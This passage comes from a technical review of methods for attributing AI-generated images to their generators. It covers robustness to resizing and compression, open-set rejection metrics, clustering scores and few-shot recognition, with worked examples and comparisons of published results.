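Their description doesn't say whether the degradation came before or after this step, but it probably came after. If it had come before, a 1024-pixel image at quarter size would have been 256 pixels wide, about the same as the clean version, and accuracy on 23 of the 31 generators should hardly have changed. Instead, mean accuracy fell by 31 points.

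In that case, the test degrades images much more than its labels indicate. A 256-pixel image reduced to quarter size is 64 pixels wide, which is a sixteenth of the original width for most generators and an eighth for the two that output 512-pixel images. A 3-pixel blur corresponds to 12 pixels in a 1024-pixel original, and one JPEG block corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels.

The scores therefore measure how well classifiers of small images handle degraded versions of those images. They don't show what happens when a website halves a 1024-pixel image. That might barely affect these classifiers, because they would have shrunk the image to 256 pixels anyway, but a classifier that works at native resolution could lose its best evidence.

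### Lost evidence or unfamiliar evidence

A classifier can fail on a blurred image because the blur has removed the fingerprint, or because what remains of the fingerprint looks unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the classifier on blurred images can separate these two causes. Mou and colleagues mostly tested classifiers trained on clean images, so most of their results can't show which cause is responsible.

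For their 13-way task, Xu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of four altered versions of the dataset: one blurred, one smoothed with an edge-preserving filter, one with added noise, and one partly regenerated by SDXL. Accuracy fell only modestly each time. Much of the evidence identifying the generator must therefore have survived, at least at the strengths they used, although some of it may have been style rather than a low-level fingerprint.

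A harder resizing test used Magnific AI, a generative upscaler, which enlarged images fourfold and generated new texture. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 70.0%. The test used only ten images from each of three generators, so the 95% interval around 70% is roughly 54% to 86%, and the true loss could be small or very large.

Livne and colleagues made RPA more robust by training it on seven copies of the DRAGON training set, one clean and six in which every image had a single corruption. The corruptions were JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 90, blur with $\sigma$ up to 4, or resizing to between 384 and 768 pixels. This model scored 98.0% on clean images, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary version. Across 15 test conditions covering compression, blur, resizing and cropping, its accuracy declined gradually, and heavy blur reduced it the most.

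There is a strong case for training this way, because it reduces performance on clean images only slightly. The curves are weaker evidence about unfamiliar processing, because three of the four kinds of degradation were also in the training data. Training images also had at most one corruption each, whereas a website may shrink an image and then compress it.

Livne and colleagues tested resizing and cropping only on the 20 generators that output 1024 × 1024 images, because resizing to a fixed size would scale images from the other five by a different factor. This makes the curves easier to interpret, but leaves out the generators with smaller outputs. The classifier could still choose any of the 25 names, so the restriction didn't make the task easier by removing wrong answers.

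Cropping was the only operation absent from training. It should do little harm to RPA because RPA classifies each 64-pixel patch separately. The ordinary model reached 97.6% accuracy with four patches, the number in a 128 × 128 pixel crop.

The position of the crop may matter more than its size. A centre crop from 1024 to 512 pixels starts at pixel 256, so the patches line up with the grid of a decoder that upsamples eightfold, as they did in training. A crop starting at pixel 253 would break this alignment. RPA's three layers have a combined stride of 8 pixels, so the shift could change its output. Using random crop positions would test this with little extra work.

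### How much of the image a classifier needs

Livne and colleagues also trained a separate RPA model for each of seven patch sizes, using 75 images from each of the same 20 generators:

| Patch size (pixels) | Accuracy from one patch | Accuracy from all patches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69.8% | 96.3% |
| 32 | 81.3% | 98.0% |
| 64 | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 256 | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| 512 | 61.8% | 73.4% |
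| 1024 (whole image) | 51.7% | 51.7% |

One 128-pixel patch gave far better results than the whole image, even though the whole image contains 64 such patches. This is probably because smaller patches provide many more training examples. Below 128 pixels, the loss of evidence in a single patch outweighs the benefit of more training examples, but averaging over more patches makes up for it. Training on the same number of patches at every size would separate the two effects.

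Yu and colleagues found that a small patch of a GAN image can be attributed as accurately as the full image, but the patch size needed depends on the subject. For 128-pixel images, it was about 24 × 24 pixels for faces and 52 × 52 for bedrooms. *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* (2023) trains a network to extract fingerprints from 128-pixel images. On larger images, averaging the fingerprints from a 3 × 3 grid of windows raised identification accuracy from 87.9% to 94.0%, but a 4 × 4 grid did not improve it further.

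Whole-image classifiers are usually more accurate with larger inputs. Xu and colleagues trained theirs at six sizes from 128 to 1024 pixels and found that accuracy generally rose with size. *Towards Discovery and Attribution of Open-world GAN Generated Images* (2021) reported the same trend for GANs between 64 and 256 pixels.

Resizing could explain part of the rise in Xu and colleagues' results. Four of their 12 generators output 512-pixel images and eight output 1024-pixel ones. At an input size of 1024 pixels, the images from the first four are enlarged, which makes them easy to separate from the rest. At 128 pixels, all the images are shrunk, so this clue is much weaker.

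The same problem affects their most striking result, in which a classifier trained on 2 × 2 pixel patches scored 22.3%, compared with 7.7% for guessing. They resized each image's shorter side to 512 pixels before cutting the patch from the centre. This smoothed the images from eight generators and left those from the other four unchanged. A classifier that could only distinguish photographs, 512-pixel outputs and 1024-pixel outputs would score 3/13, or 23.1%. Four pixels are unlikely to be enough to separate those groups perfectly, and they also carry colour, so the classifier probably used a mixture of cues. The result shows that a classifier can beat chance using very little of an image, but it doesn't show that four pixels contain a generator's fingerprint.

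All these studies trained and tested each classifier at a single input size. They measure how much usable evidence each size provides, but they don't test whether a classifier trained at one size works at another.

### Cropping or resizing before classification

When a network accepts only a fixed input size, researchers must crop or resize larger images, and the choice can change the result. In *SIDBench*, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2024) compared the two for detection, not attribution. They ran existing detectors on Synthbuster, once on cropped images and once on images resized to 256 pixels (224 for the detectors built on CLIP).

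Most detectors had similar average accuracy with cropping and resizing, but their accuracy on individual generators differed. UnivFD's average was about the same, yet its accuracy varied much more between generators with cropping. Two detectors trained on latent diffusion images did much better with cropping, while DE-FAKE did much better with resizing. DE-FAKE also uses a caption generated from the image, and Schinas and Papadopoulos suggest that resizing keeps the whole scene available for the caption.

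The size gap between Synthbuster's photographs and its generated images may have affected these results. The comparison still shows that a single average can hide opposite changes. An attribution study could test each classifier on both versions of every image and report the results separately for each generator.

### Accepting a new size and being accurate at it

Livne and colleagues call RPA "resolution-invariant" because the same model can run on images from 64 to 4096 pixels wide without retraining. This is useful, but it only means that the model accepts images of different sizes. The network always receives patches of 64 × 64 pixels, and the patterns in those patches may still differ from the ones it was trained on.

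Generating a larger image leaves a decoder's spectral peaks in place, but resizing the image afterwards moves them. The table shows where a peak at 1/8 of a cycle per pixel ends up when someone shrinks a 1024-pixel image:

| Width after resizing | Position of the peak | Within the range of RPA's augmented training? |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1/7 | No |
| 768 | 1/6 | Yes |
| 640 | 1/5 | Yes |
| 384 | 1/3 | Yes |
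| 256 | 1/2 | No |

A classifier that has learned to associate a generator with a peak at 1/8 could miss it at 1/5, or mistake it for another generator's trace. Training on widths from 384 to 768 pixels exposes the classifier to peaks between 1/6 and 1/3. Good accuracy at 500 pixels would then show that it can interpolate between training sizes, but not that it works at 256 pixels, where the peak lies well outside that range.

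### A test for unseen sizes

A sound test would vary the output size at generation and the resizing afterwards separately, because they change the fingerprint in different ways. For example:

| What varies | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Output size, with the same weights | Each generator's usual size | Two other sizes that it supports |
| Scale factor, applied afterwards | 1, 3/4 and 1/2 | 5/8, then 3/8 and 3/2 |
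| Resizing filter | Bicubic | Lanczos and plain pixel averaging |
| Cropping | None | Random positions, at native resolution |
| Compression | JPEG | WebP, and resizing followed by JPEG |

Researchers should first change one row at a time, then combine the changes. The factor 5/8 lies between two training factors, while 3/8 and 3/2 lie outside the training range and should be harder. Resizing filters are the formulas that compute new pixels from old ones. Holding some out matters because two ways of reaching the same size can leave different traces, as the alternating pattern showed.

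A test of 20 generators at three output sizes, with 400 images per generator at each size, needs 24,000 images. Generating them takes most of the computing time, because software can make the resized, cropped and compressed versions quickly. For any condition where accuracy falls sharply, the researchers can train a second classifier on images processed that way. If it does well, the processed images still contain evidence of their source, and the original classifier failed to generalise. If it also does badly, the processing probably destroyed that evidence.

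The results should list accuracy for each generator at each size. An average of 76% could mean that all 20 generators score 76%, or that 16 score 95% and four score zero. A classifier may also give most degraded images the same label. When Schinas and Papadopoulos blurred their test images, some detectors called almost everything generated, including photographs. These detectors' accuracy on generated images rose, although they could barely tell generated images from photographs. An attribution classifier that labelled every blurred image "Midjourney" would score 100% on blurred Midjourney images.

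Scoring each scale factor separately can also show that the ranking of methods changes with scale. In a detection study, *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the new detector stayed above 95% when images were enlarged up to twofold, while GAPL, another detector, fell to 88.2%. GAPL did better when images were shrunk to half size.

None of the studies discussed here does all of this. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* comes closest on held-out processing. Its method, SpCon, asks whether one target model produced an image. It passes the image through that model's autoencoder twice and records what changes each time. For each colour channel and each of 16 frequency bands, it then compares the energy of the two changes, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

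$$z = \ln E_1 - \ln E_2.$$

If the energies are 8 and 2, $z$ is $\ln 4$. If processing cuts both to a tenth, $z$ is still $\ln 4$, but the total energy falls from 10 to 1, which would affect a method that used the total. However, the processing happens before the first pass through the autoencoder, so it may not affect both energies equally.

SpCon's reference images include some resized by a factor of 6/8, and the tests add factors of 7/8 and 5/8. Only the tests include cropping and WebP compression. SpCon's AUROC, averaged over 35 conditions and seven target models, was 0.88 when the reference images came only from the target model and 0.97 when they also came from the other six. The best earlier method, AEDR, reached 0.82. On images that had passed through three social platforms, SpCon scored 0.86 and 0.97 respectively, which is good evidence that it can handle combined processing.

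However, the two new scale factors are close to the familiar one, and the protocol covers only processing after generation. SpCon also needs the target model's autoencoder, which the owners of commercial generators may not release. RPA does not, and DRAGON's generators are openly available, so the natural next experiment is to generate images from DRAGON's prompts at new output sizes and test the existing RPA models on them without retraining.

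## Testing whether unknown generators are rejected and grouped

A closed-set classifier needs an added rule to label an image "unknown". Open-set tests measure how well such a rule works, and some also measure how well a method groups the rejected images by source.

### Setting the threshold

Researchers divide the generators into known and unknown ones and train a classifier only on the known ones. The classifier then gives each test image a confidence score. A common choice is the largest softmax probability. If $l_k$ is the classifier's raw output for generator $k$, the score is

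$$s = \max_k \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

If $s$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, the method names the highest-scoring generator. Otherwise it labels the image "unknown".

The threshold should come only from images of known generators, because labelled images from unknown generators aren't available in real use. A typical rule sets $\tau$ at the 5th percentile of the scores of held-out known images, so that the method wrongly rejects about 5% of known images. Choosing the threshold that best separates the known and unknown test images would use the test labels to tune the method. But a threshold based only on known images doesn't limit how many unknown images the method accepts.

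### Scoring naming and rejection together

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) compares two quantities at each threshold:

$$\text{CCR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{known images correctly named with } s \ge \tau}{\text{all known images}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{unknown images with } s \ge \tau}{\text{all unknown images}}.$$

Lowering $\tau$ from its highest value to its lowest traces a curve of CCR against FPR. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method. Ignoring ties, this area equals the probability that a random known image is labeled correctly and scores higher than a random unknown image.

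Suppose a classifier knows generators A, B and C, and the test has six images from them and four from unknown generators:

| Score | True source | Highest-scoring name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | A | A |
| 0.95 | B | A |
| 0.92 | C | C |
| 0.90 | A | B |
| 0.85 | Unknown | B |
| 0.80 | B | B |
| 0.70 | C | A |
| 0.60 | Unknown | C |
| 0.50 | Unknown | A |
| 0.40 | Unknown | A |

At a threshold of 0.9, the method accepts no images from unknown generators and correctly attributes two of the six from known generators. At 0.75, it correctly attributes three of the known images but accepts one of the four unknown ones. Lowering the threshold further adds no correct attributions. The area is therefore $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{6} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{3}{6} \approx 0.46$.

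AUROC ignores the names. Here it is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. That is true of 22 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92, even though the classifier misnames half the known images. In general, if $a$ is the closed-set accuracy,

$$a + \text{AUROC} - 1 \;\le\; \text{area under OSCR} \;\le\; \min(a, \text{AUROC}).$$

To get a high OSCR, a method must both name known generators correctly and separate their images from those of unknown generators. But like AUROC, OSCR covers all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how well a threshold chosen in advance will work.

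### POSE and three kinds of unknown generator

*Progressive Open Space Expansion for Open-Set Model Attribution* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method, POSE, and a benchmark, OSMA, that tests different kinds of unknown generator separately.

POSE trains the classifier on slightly altered copies of images from known generators. A network with two convolutional layers makes these copies by learning to reproduce the images almost exactly. Its small errors are invisible but alter the fingerprint, so the copies resemble images from a slightly different generator. POSE adds one such network in each pass through the data. A diversity term pushes the new network's copies away from those of an earlier network in the classifier's feature space but keeps them close to the originals, because distant copies would be too easy to reject.

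The classifier learns to name the known generators and to separate the originals from the copies. For the second task, it uses a triplet loss:

$$\big[\lVert x_a - x_p \rVert^2 - \lVert x_a - x_n \rVert^2 + m\big]_+.$$

Here $x_a$ and $x_p$ are the features of two images from the same class, $x_n$ comes from an image of a different class, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The margin $m$ is 0.3. If the squared distance from $x_a$ to $x_p$ is 0.2 and that from $x_a$ to $x_n$ is 0.4, the loss is 0.1. With the first distance unchanged, the loss falls to zero once the second squared distance reaches 0.5.

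To check that such small networks can imitate a real generator, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained one to give StyleGAN3 images the average frequency spectrum of StyleGAN2 images, and it largely succeeded. Unlike that network, POSE's networks have no real generator's images as a target, so only a test on real unknown generators can show whether the images they produce are useful.

OSMA has 15 known classes, made up of 14 models and a class for photographs, and 53 unknown models. Ten of these differ from a known model only in their random seed. Another 22 combine a familiar training set with a new architecture, and 21 combine a familiar architecture with a new training set. In each cell after the accuracy column, the first figure is AUROC and the second is the area under OSCR, both as percentages averaged over five splits:

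| Method | Accuracy on known classes | New seed | New architecture | New training set | All unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged residuals (Marra and colleagues) | 55.3 | 69.2 / 49.2 | 70.0 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 48.6 | 68.9 / 49.1 |
| Yu and colleagues' network | 85.7 | 53.1 / 51.0 | 69.0 / 64.2 | 78.8 / 72.2 | 69.9 / 64.9 |
| DNA-Det | 93.6 | 61.5 / 59.3 | 80.9 / 76.5 | 66.1 / 63.3 | 71.4 / 68.0 |
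| RepMix | 93.7 | 54.7 / 53.3 | 72.9 / 70.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 71.7 / 69.4 |
| POSE's network, ordinary training | 90.7 | 62.0 / 60.6 | 76.0 / 72.9 | 77.0 / 73.9 | 73.8 / 71.0 |
| POSE | 94.8 | 68.2 / 67.3 | 84.2 / 81.6 | 88.2 / 85.6 | 82.8 / 80.5 |

New seeds were the hardest test for every method except averaged residuals, which did slightly worse on new training sets. Yu and colleagues' network had separated ten ProGAN copies almost perfectly after training on all ten, but here it ranked known images above those from new copies only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A fingerprint that a classifier can learn from labelled examples may therefore help little in rejecting images from a model it has never seen.

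The averaged residuals show the same pattern as the ten-image example. They had the best AUROC on new seeds, slightly ahead of POSE, but scored 18 points lower than POSE on OSCR because so many images from known generators were attributed to the wrong generator.

DNA-Det did poorly on new training sets, as expected from its design, which targets architectures rather than individual models. Accepting a retrained ProGAN as a ProGAN is correct for architecture-level attribution but an error in OSMA, which requires identifying the exact model.

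POSE's 88.2% on models trained on new datasets may partly reflect subject matter. These models generate subjects such as cows, kitchens and churches, whereas most of the known models generate faces, bedrooms, cats or buses. The test also includes photographs from two new collections, which the classifier should accept as real. A method that rejects every unfamiliar subject would therefore score worse, but the photographs can't show whether unfamiliar subjects make generated images easier to reject.

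In a smaller experiment, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained POSE on photographs and images from one ProGAN, then fine-tuned that ProGAN by different amounts. POSE clearly separated the fine-tuned model from the original once the weights in each layer had changed by about 1.9% on average. How well a method rejects a fine-tuned model therefore depends on how much fine-tuning changed its weights, which benchmarks rarely report.

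### RPA on ten held-out generators

OSMA's generators are mostly GANs. Livne and colleagues tested rejection on much newer generators, using RPA and OpenFake. They trained on 17 generators and held out the other ten, repeating this for five random splits. They used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct generator from 1 to about 0.81. This makes the classifier less confident on images from known generators, but they say it widens the gap between those images and images from unknown generators.

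| Measure | Mean over five draws | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 17 known generators | 95.8% | 1.3 points |
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.033 |
| Area under OSCR | 0.875 | 0.037 |

The best draw reached an OSCR area of 0.918. Even perfect naming of the known generators would raise the mean only to 0.896, so naming them is not the main problem.

The results look less impressive at a fixed threshold. When Livne and colleagues set it to accept 95% of known images, RPA rejected only about 52% of unknown ones, averaged over all the held-out generators in the five draws. It gave the rest the name of a known generator. The rate varied widely:

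| Held-out generator | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| DreamShaper, a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 88% |
| Eight members of the Flux family | 46–84% |
| SDXL and four fine-tunes | 8–41% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6 | 3% each |

The SDXL results fit Livne and colleagues' view that fine-tunes of known models are the hardest to reject, and Midjourney 6 is closely related to Midjourney 7, which was among the known generators. But DreamShaper is also a fine-tune, and RPA usually rejected it. DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 are the only members of their families in the benchmark, yet RPA almost always accepted them. One possible cause is shared processing, since some of OpenFake's commercial images came from outside collections. Comparing the files' sizes and compression settings would be an easy first check.

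### Forensic self-descriptions

Livne and colleagues compare their best draw with a score of 0.913 from *Forensic Self-Descriptions Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Azizpour and Stamm, 2025). That paper's method avoids learning its features from known generators, because such features may miss what distinguishes a new one.

The method first trains eight filters on photographs to predict each pixel from its neighbours in an 11 × 11 square. Subtracting the predictions from an image leaves eight residuals. For each image, it then fits eight new filters that predict each residual value from the values around it, at three scales. The 960 weights of these filters are the image's forensic self-description.

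To attribute images, Nguyen and colleagues model each known source's self-descriptions as a mixture of bell curves. They attribute a new image to the source under which its self-description is most likely, or reject it if even that likelihood is below a threshold. They tested this on five known sources (ImageNet photographs, ProGAN, StyleGAN, StyleGAN3 and Stable Diffusion 1.4) and four unknown ones (StyleGAN2, Stable Diffusion 3, DALL·E 3 and Firefly):

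| Method | Accuracy on known sources | Area under OSCR |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 57.0% | 0.304 |
| POSE | 91.3% | 0.608 |
| RepMix | 98.2% | 0.741 |
| Fang and colleagues' open-set method | 98.8% | 0.852 |
| Forensic self-descriptions | 96.4% | 0.913 |

RepMix named known sources more accurately than self-descriptions did but had a much lower OSCR, so the advantage of self-descriptions must lie in rejection.

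The 0.913 can't be ranked against RPA's 0.875, because the two tests used different images, different generators and different numbers of known classes. POSE's OSCR area was 0.805 on OSMA but only 0.608 here, which shows how much such differences can matter. The 0.913 also comes from a single split, while 0.875 is an average over five. A score of 0.913 on one split would be unremarkable for RPA, since it is only about one standard deviation above RPA's mean. Comparing 0.913 with RPA's best split isn't fair either, because Livne and colleagues could identify that split only after seeing the results.

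Firefly's images are also larger, at least 1536 pixels on the shorter side, while Nguyen and colleagues' supplement lists known generators with outputs of up to 1024 pixels per side. The self-description doesn't record an image's dimensions, but the statistics of neighbouring pixels can change with scale, which could make Firefly easier to reject. Running both methods on the same five OpenFake draws would settle the comparison, but it would be slow because fitting a self-description takes about nine seconds per image, compared with about three milliseconds for RPA.

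### Face-trace on WILD and outside collections

Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026), in *Face-trace*, tested rejection on WILD's ten known and ten unknown sources of portraits. Their classifier uses frozen features from I-JEPA, a network pretrained to predict hidden parts of images. Instead of the largest probability, it uses an energy score:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{l_k}.$$

Low energy suggests a known generator. Unlike softmax, energy depends on the overall level of the outputs. With two known generators, outputs of (8, 4) and (3, −1) both give a top probability of 0.98, but their energies are −8.02 and −3.02. The second image matches both generators much less strongly, which raises its energy but leaves its top probability unchanged.

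Infantino and colleagues set each threshold to reject 5% of the known images in a validation set:

| Score | Known images accepted | Unknown images rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 94.7% | 44.1% | 88.5% |
| Generalised entropy | 94.8% | 45.4% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 94.5% | 48.0% | 88.6% |

The choice of score made little difference. As with RPA, an AUROC of nearly 0.9 corresponded to rejecting only about half of the unknown images. WILD's looser control over its unknown images should, if anything, have made them easier to reject.

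The harm depends on how many images come from unknown generators. At these rates, if half of 1,000 incoming images did, Face-trace would accept about 473 images from known generators and 260 from unknown ones, so at least 35% of the names it gave would be wrong. If only a tenth did, about 6% of the names would go to images from unknown generators. An investigator would need a stricter threshold in the first case, which would also reject more images from known generators.

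Infantino and colleagues then added images from three outside collections. These included 1,000 images from DALL·E 3, a known generator, and 1,000 from StyleGAN2, one of WILD's unknown generators. Another 2,000 came from AttGAN and a latent diffusion model, neither of which is in WILD. Face-trace correctly attributed most of the DALL·E 3 images but rejected only 45% of those from the other generators. Its rejection rate was already low on WILD, at 48%, so the new collections made little difference.

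### Learning from unlabelled images

Investigators often have large numbers of images of uncertain origin, but a threshold set using only known images makes no use of them. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, used such images for the narrower task of deciding whether DALL·E 3 produced an image.

They first trained a simple classifier on CLIP features, using 200 labelled images from DALL·E 3 and 67 from each of three other generators. They then continued training with 938 unlabelled images from 14 sources, treating all of them as "not DALL·E 3". On its own, this would teach the classifier to answer "not DALL·E 3" every time. To prevent that, they minimised a weighted sum of two losses,

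$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda L_{\text{unlabelled}},$$

and chose $\lambda$ to keep the loss on the labelled images close to twice its original value. The 14 sources included DALL·E 3 itself, so some of the assumed labels were wrong, as they would be in practice.

| Comparison with DALL·E 3 | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| Firefly | 0.926 | 0.942 |
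| SDXL | 0.862 | 0.903 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.927 |

The gain is modest but useful, since it removes about a quarter of the ranking errors. However, Midjourney, Firefly and SDXL each supplied 67 of the unlabelled images, so they weren't strictly unseen. Thieu and colleagues also assembled the "internet" images from existing datasets, with equal numbers from each source. A real web sample would be less balanced and might contain very few images from the newest generator. The result shows that unlabelled images from a generator can help a classifier reject images from it, but not that the method prepares the classifier for a generator released later.

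### Measuring how well images are grouped

Rejected images may come from several unknown generators, which clustering algorithms try to separate by grouping images with similar features. Some algorithms, such as k-means, need the number of groups in advance. HDBSCAN, which RPA and Face-trace both use, estimates that number by finding dense regions in the feature space, and can leave isolated images out as noise.

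Cluster names are arbitrary, so ordinary accuracy doesn't apply. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares pairs of images instead. Let $A$ be the share of pairs that come from the same generator, $B$ the share in the same cluster, and $S$ the share for which both are true. Random grouping would give $S \approx AB$ in a large collection, so

$$\text{ARI} \approx \frac{S - AB}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - AB}.$$

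A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its generator. The uncertainty of a set of labels with shares $p_i$ is its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. If $I$ is the reduction in uncertainty, a common version is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_{\text{generators}} + H_{\text{clusters}})}.$$

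This also ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose ten generators supply equally many images, and an algorithm merges three pairs of generators but makes no other mistakes, giving seven clusters. Then $A = 0.10$, $B = 0.16$ and $S = 0.10$, so the ARI is about 0.74. The entropy is 2.30 for the generators and 1.89 for the clusters, and $I$ is also 1.89, so the NMI is about 0.90. Merging four generators into one cluster and leaving the other six separate would also give seven clusters, but the ARI would be 0.57 and the NMI 0.86. The single large merger lowers the ARI more because it creates many wrong pairs.

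A third measure, purity, is the share of images that belong to the most common generator in their cluster. Using more clusters can inflate it, and putting every image in its own cluster gives a purity of 1. When Nguyen and colleagues clustered self-descriptions from eight sources, raising the number of clusters from 8 to 32 increased purity from 0.77 to 0.85 but lowered NMI from 0.69 to 0.61.

### Grouping unknown generators in practice

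Livne and colleagues applied HDBSCAN to RPA's features for the ten held-out generators and got seven clusters, with an ARI of 0.64 and an NMI of 0.84. They report that HDBSCAN merged only generators from the same family, such as Flux. The scores are consistent with this, since such mergers alone could lower the ARI to between 0.57 and 0.74.

These figures come from the best of the five draws; the averages were 0.54 and 0.78, and the number of clusters ranged from five to nine. Giving other algorithms the true number of generators hardly helped, with average ARIs between 0.44 and 0.57. Livne and colleagues also report a purity of 0.98 for the best draw, but purity in the usual sense can't exceed 0.70 with ten equally common generators and seven clusters. The figure may measure how much of each generator's output ends up in a single cluster, which doesn't fall when several generators share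 one.

The experiment also skipped the rejection step and clustered all the held-out images. This matters most for DALL·E 3. Its images formed a clean cluster, but almost none of them would have reached the clustering stage in a complete system, because RPA would have rejected so few.

A rejection rule based on density might catch such images. *Proto-LeakNet* (Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato, 2026) estimates how densely images from known generators fill each region of the feature space, so a method could reject images that fall in sparse regions. This would help only if DALL·E 3's images lie away from those of the known generators. Clustering images from known and unknown generators together would show whether they do, but RPA clustered only images from unknown ones.

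Face-trace rejected images from the WILD dataset first, then clustered the rejected ones with HDBSCAN. This produced ten clusters for the ten unknown generators, with an ARI of 0.81 and an NMI of 0.90. The count was correct only because two errors cancelled out. HDBSCAN split DALL·E 1 across two clusters and put Nvidia Sana and Tencent Hunyuan in the same one. The scores exclude images that HDBSCAN marked as noise and the 52% of unknown images that Face-trace had already accepted.

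For clustering, Face-trace combines I-JEPA features with forensic self-descriptions. Infantino and colleagues compared different features on all of WILD's unknown images, without the rejection step:

| Features | Clusters | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 8 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA, after training to name the known generators | 2 | 0.00 |
| Forensic self-descriptions | 7 | 0.66 |
| Self-descriptions and trained I-JEPA | 9 | 0.87 |

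Training I-JEPA's features to separate known generators made them useless on their own for separating new ones, although they still helped when combined with the self-descriptions. RPA's features had the same kind of training but grouped unknown generators fairly well. This may be because RPA learned from raw pixels at native resolution, while Face-trace shrank its images to 224 pixels before extracting I-JEPA features.

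The clustering results also depend on the settings. Across four settings, HDBSCAN found between 6 and 11 clusters, and the ARI ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. Infantino and colleagues compared these settings on the same unknown generators they used to evaluate the method. If they chose the settings from this comparison, the clustering scores are somewhat optimistic, even though the rejection threshold was set using only known images. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one group of held-out generators and report results on another.

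Ordinary processing lowered the ARI much more. WILD includes copies of its images altered by one to three random operations, such as compression, resizing or blur. The ARI fell from 0.87 on the originals to 0.40 after one operation, 0.28 after two and 0.15 after three.

In real use, rejected images arrive over time. Face-trace compares each one with its existing clusters and stores the images that match none. Once it has stored 700, it clusters them and keeps any new group that is large and compact enough. Starting with clusters for seven of WILD's unknown generators, it found the other three. In two of three further trials with different starting generators, it missed one new generator.

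The outside collections were harder. Face-trace formed two new clusters for the two generators absent from WILD, but their ARI was only 0.33 because many AttGAN images ended up in the latent diffusion cluster. A method can therefore find the right number of new generators without separating their images correctly.

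## Testing recognition of new generators from a few examples

With a few images from a new generator, an investigator can compare later images with these examples and name the generator, rather than only rejecting or grouping its images. This often doesn't require retraining the attribution network.

Few-shot tests measure how well a method recognises new generators from a few labelled images. Researchers first train a network on images from other generators, or only on photographs, and usually freeze its features. They then pick a few labelled images, often ten, from each new generator. Some fit a small classifier to these examples, typically a single layer that turns the features into one score per generator. Others instead match each test image to the most similar examples. Every test image comes from a generator with examples, so its correct label is always among the options.

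Matching a test image to the closest individual example can give a different answer from matching it to the closest generator average. Suppose the feature is a single number. Two examples from generator A have the values 4 and 14, two from generator B have 1 and 3, and the test image has 5. The closest example is A's 4, so matching to individual examples attributes the image to A. The averages are 9 for A and 2 for B, so matching to averages attributes it to B.

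### What information each method receives

A method that sees only the image can't name a new generator without examples of its output. The term "zero-shot" can hide this. In *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution*, for instance, it means that the network never trained on the target generator, but the method still needs images from that generator for comparison.

*Which Model Generated This Image?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is an early few-shot study that tested only whether one particular generator had made an image. Its method, OCC-CLIP, uses 50 images from the target generator by default, plus ordinary photographs as counterexamples. It keeps CLIP frozen and learns only two text prompts, one for the target and one for everything else. With Stable Diffusion as the target, its average AUROC against seven other generators was 0.955.

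Telling one generator from one rival is much easier than choosing among many. Suppose a method scores the right generator above any single rival 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. With 25 generators, it would score the right one above all 24 rivals only $0.95^{24} \approx 29\%$ of the time. OCC-CLIP also trains a separate detector for each generator, and scores from different detectors may not be comparable. When Livne and colleagues used it to choose among DRAGON's 25 generators, it scored 8.6%.

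Few-shot methods also start with very different amounts of information:

| Method | Generated images used in earlier training | Examples from each new generator | What the examples change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPA | 750 from each of 25 or 27 generators | 1 or 10 | A new final layer |
| OmniDFA | At least 20,000 from each of 30 generators | 10 | Nothing |
| LIDA | None, only photographs | 1, 5 or 10 | The whole network |
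| Simulated fingerprints | None, only altered photographs | 100 | Nothing |
| Matching with CLIP | None labelled by generator | 1 to 100 | Nothing |
| OCC-CLIP | None labelled by generator | 50 | Two text prompts |

### Few-shot results on GenImage

Livne and colleagues froze RPA after training it on OpenFake or DRAGON, then fitted a new final layer to a few GenImage images per class. They compared it with LIDA's published scores:

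| Method | One example per class | Ten examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| RPA, trained on OpenFake | 47.7% | 72.0% |
| RPA, trained on DRAGON | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| LIDA | 40.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 21.4% |
| Chance | 11.1% | 11.1% |

They describe the nine classes as generators, but GenImage has only eight. In LIDA's test, the ninth class is real photographs. RPA's test follows the same protocol, so its ninth class is presumably real photographs too.

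LIDA, from *Attribution as Retrieval*, treats attribution as a search through stored examples. It first removes most of the scene by using only the last three of the eight binary digits that store each colour value from 0 to 255. If all three are zero, which happens when the value is a multiple of 8, LIDA changes the value to 0. Otherwise it changes the value to 255. For example, 104 becomes 0 and 101 becomes 255. This leaves a noisy pattern in which small differences between generators may be easier to see.

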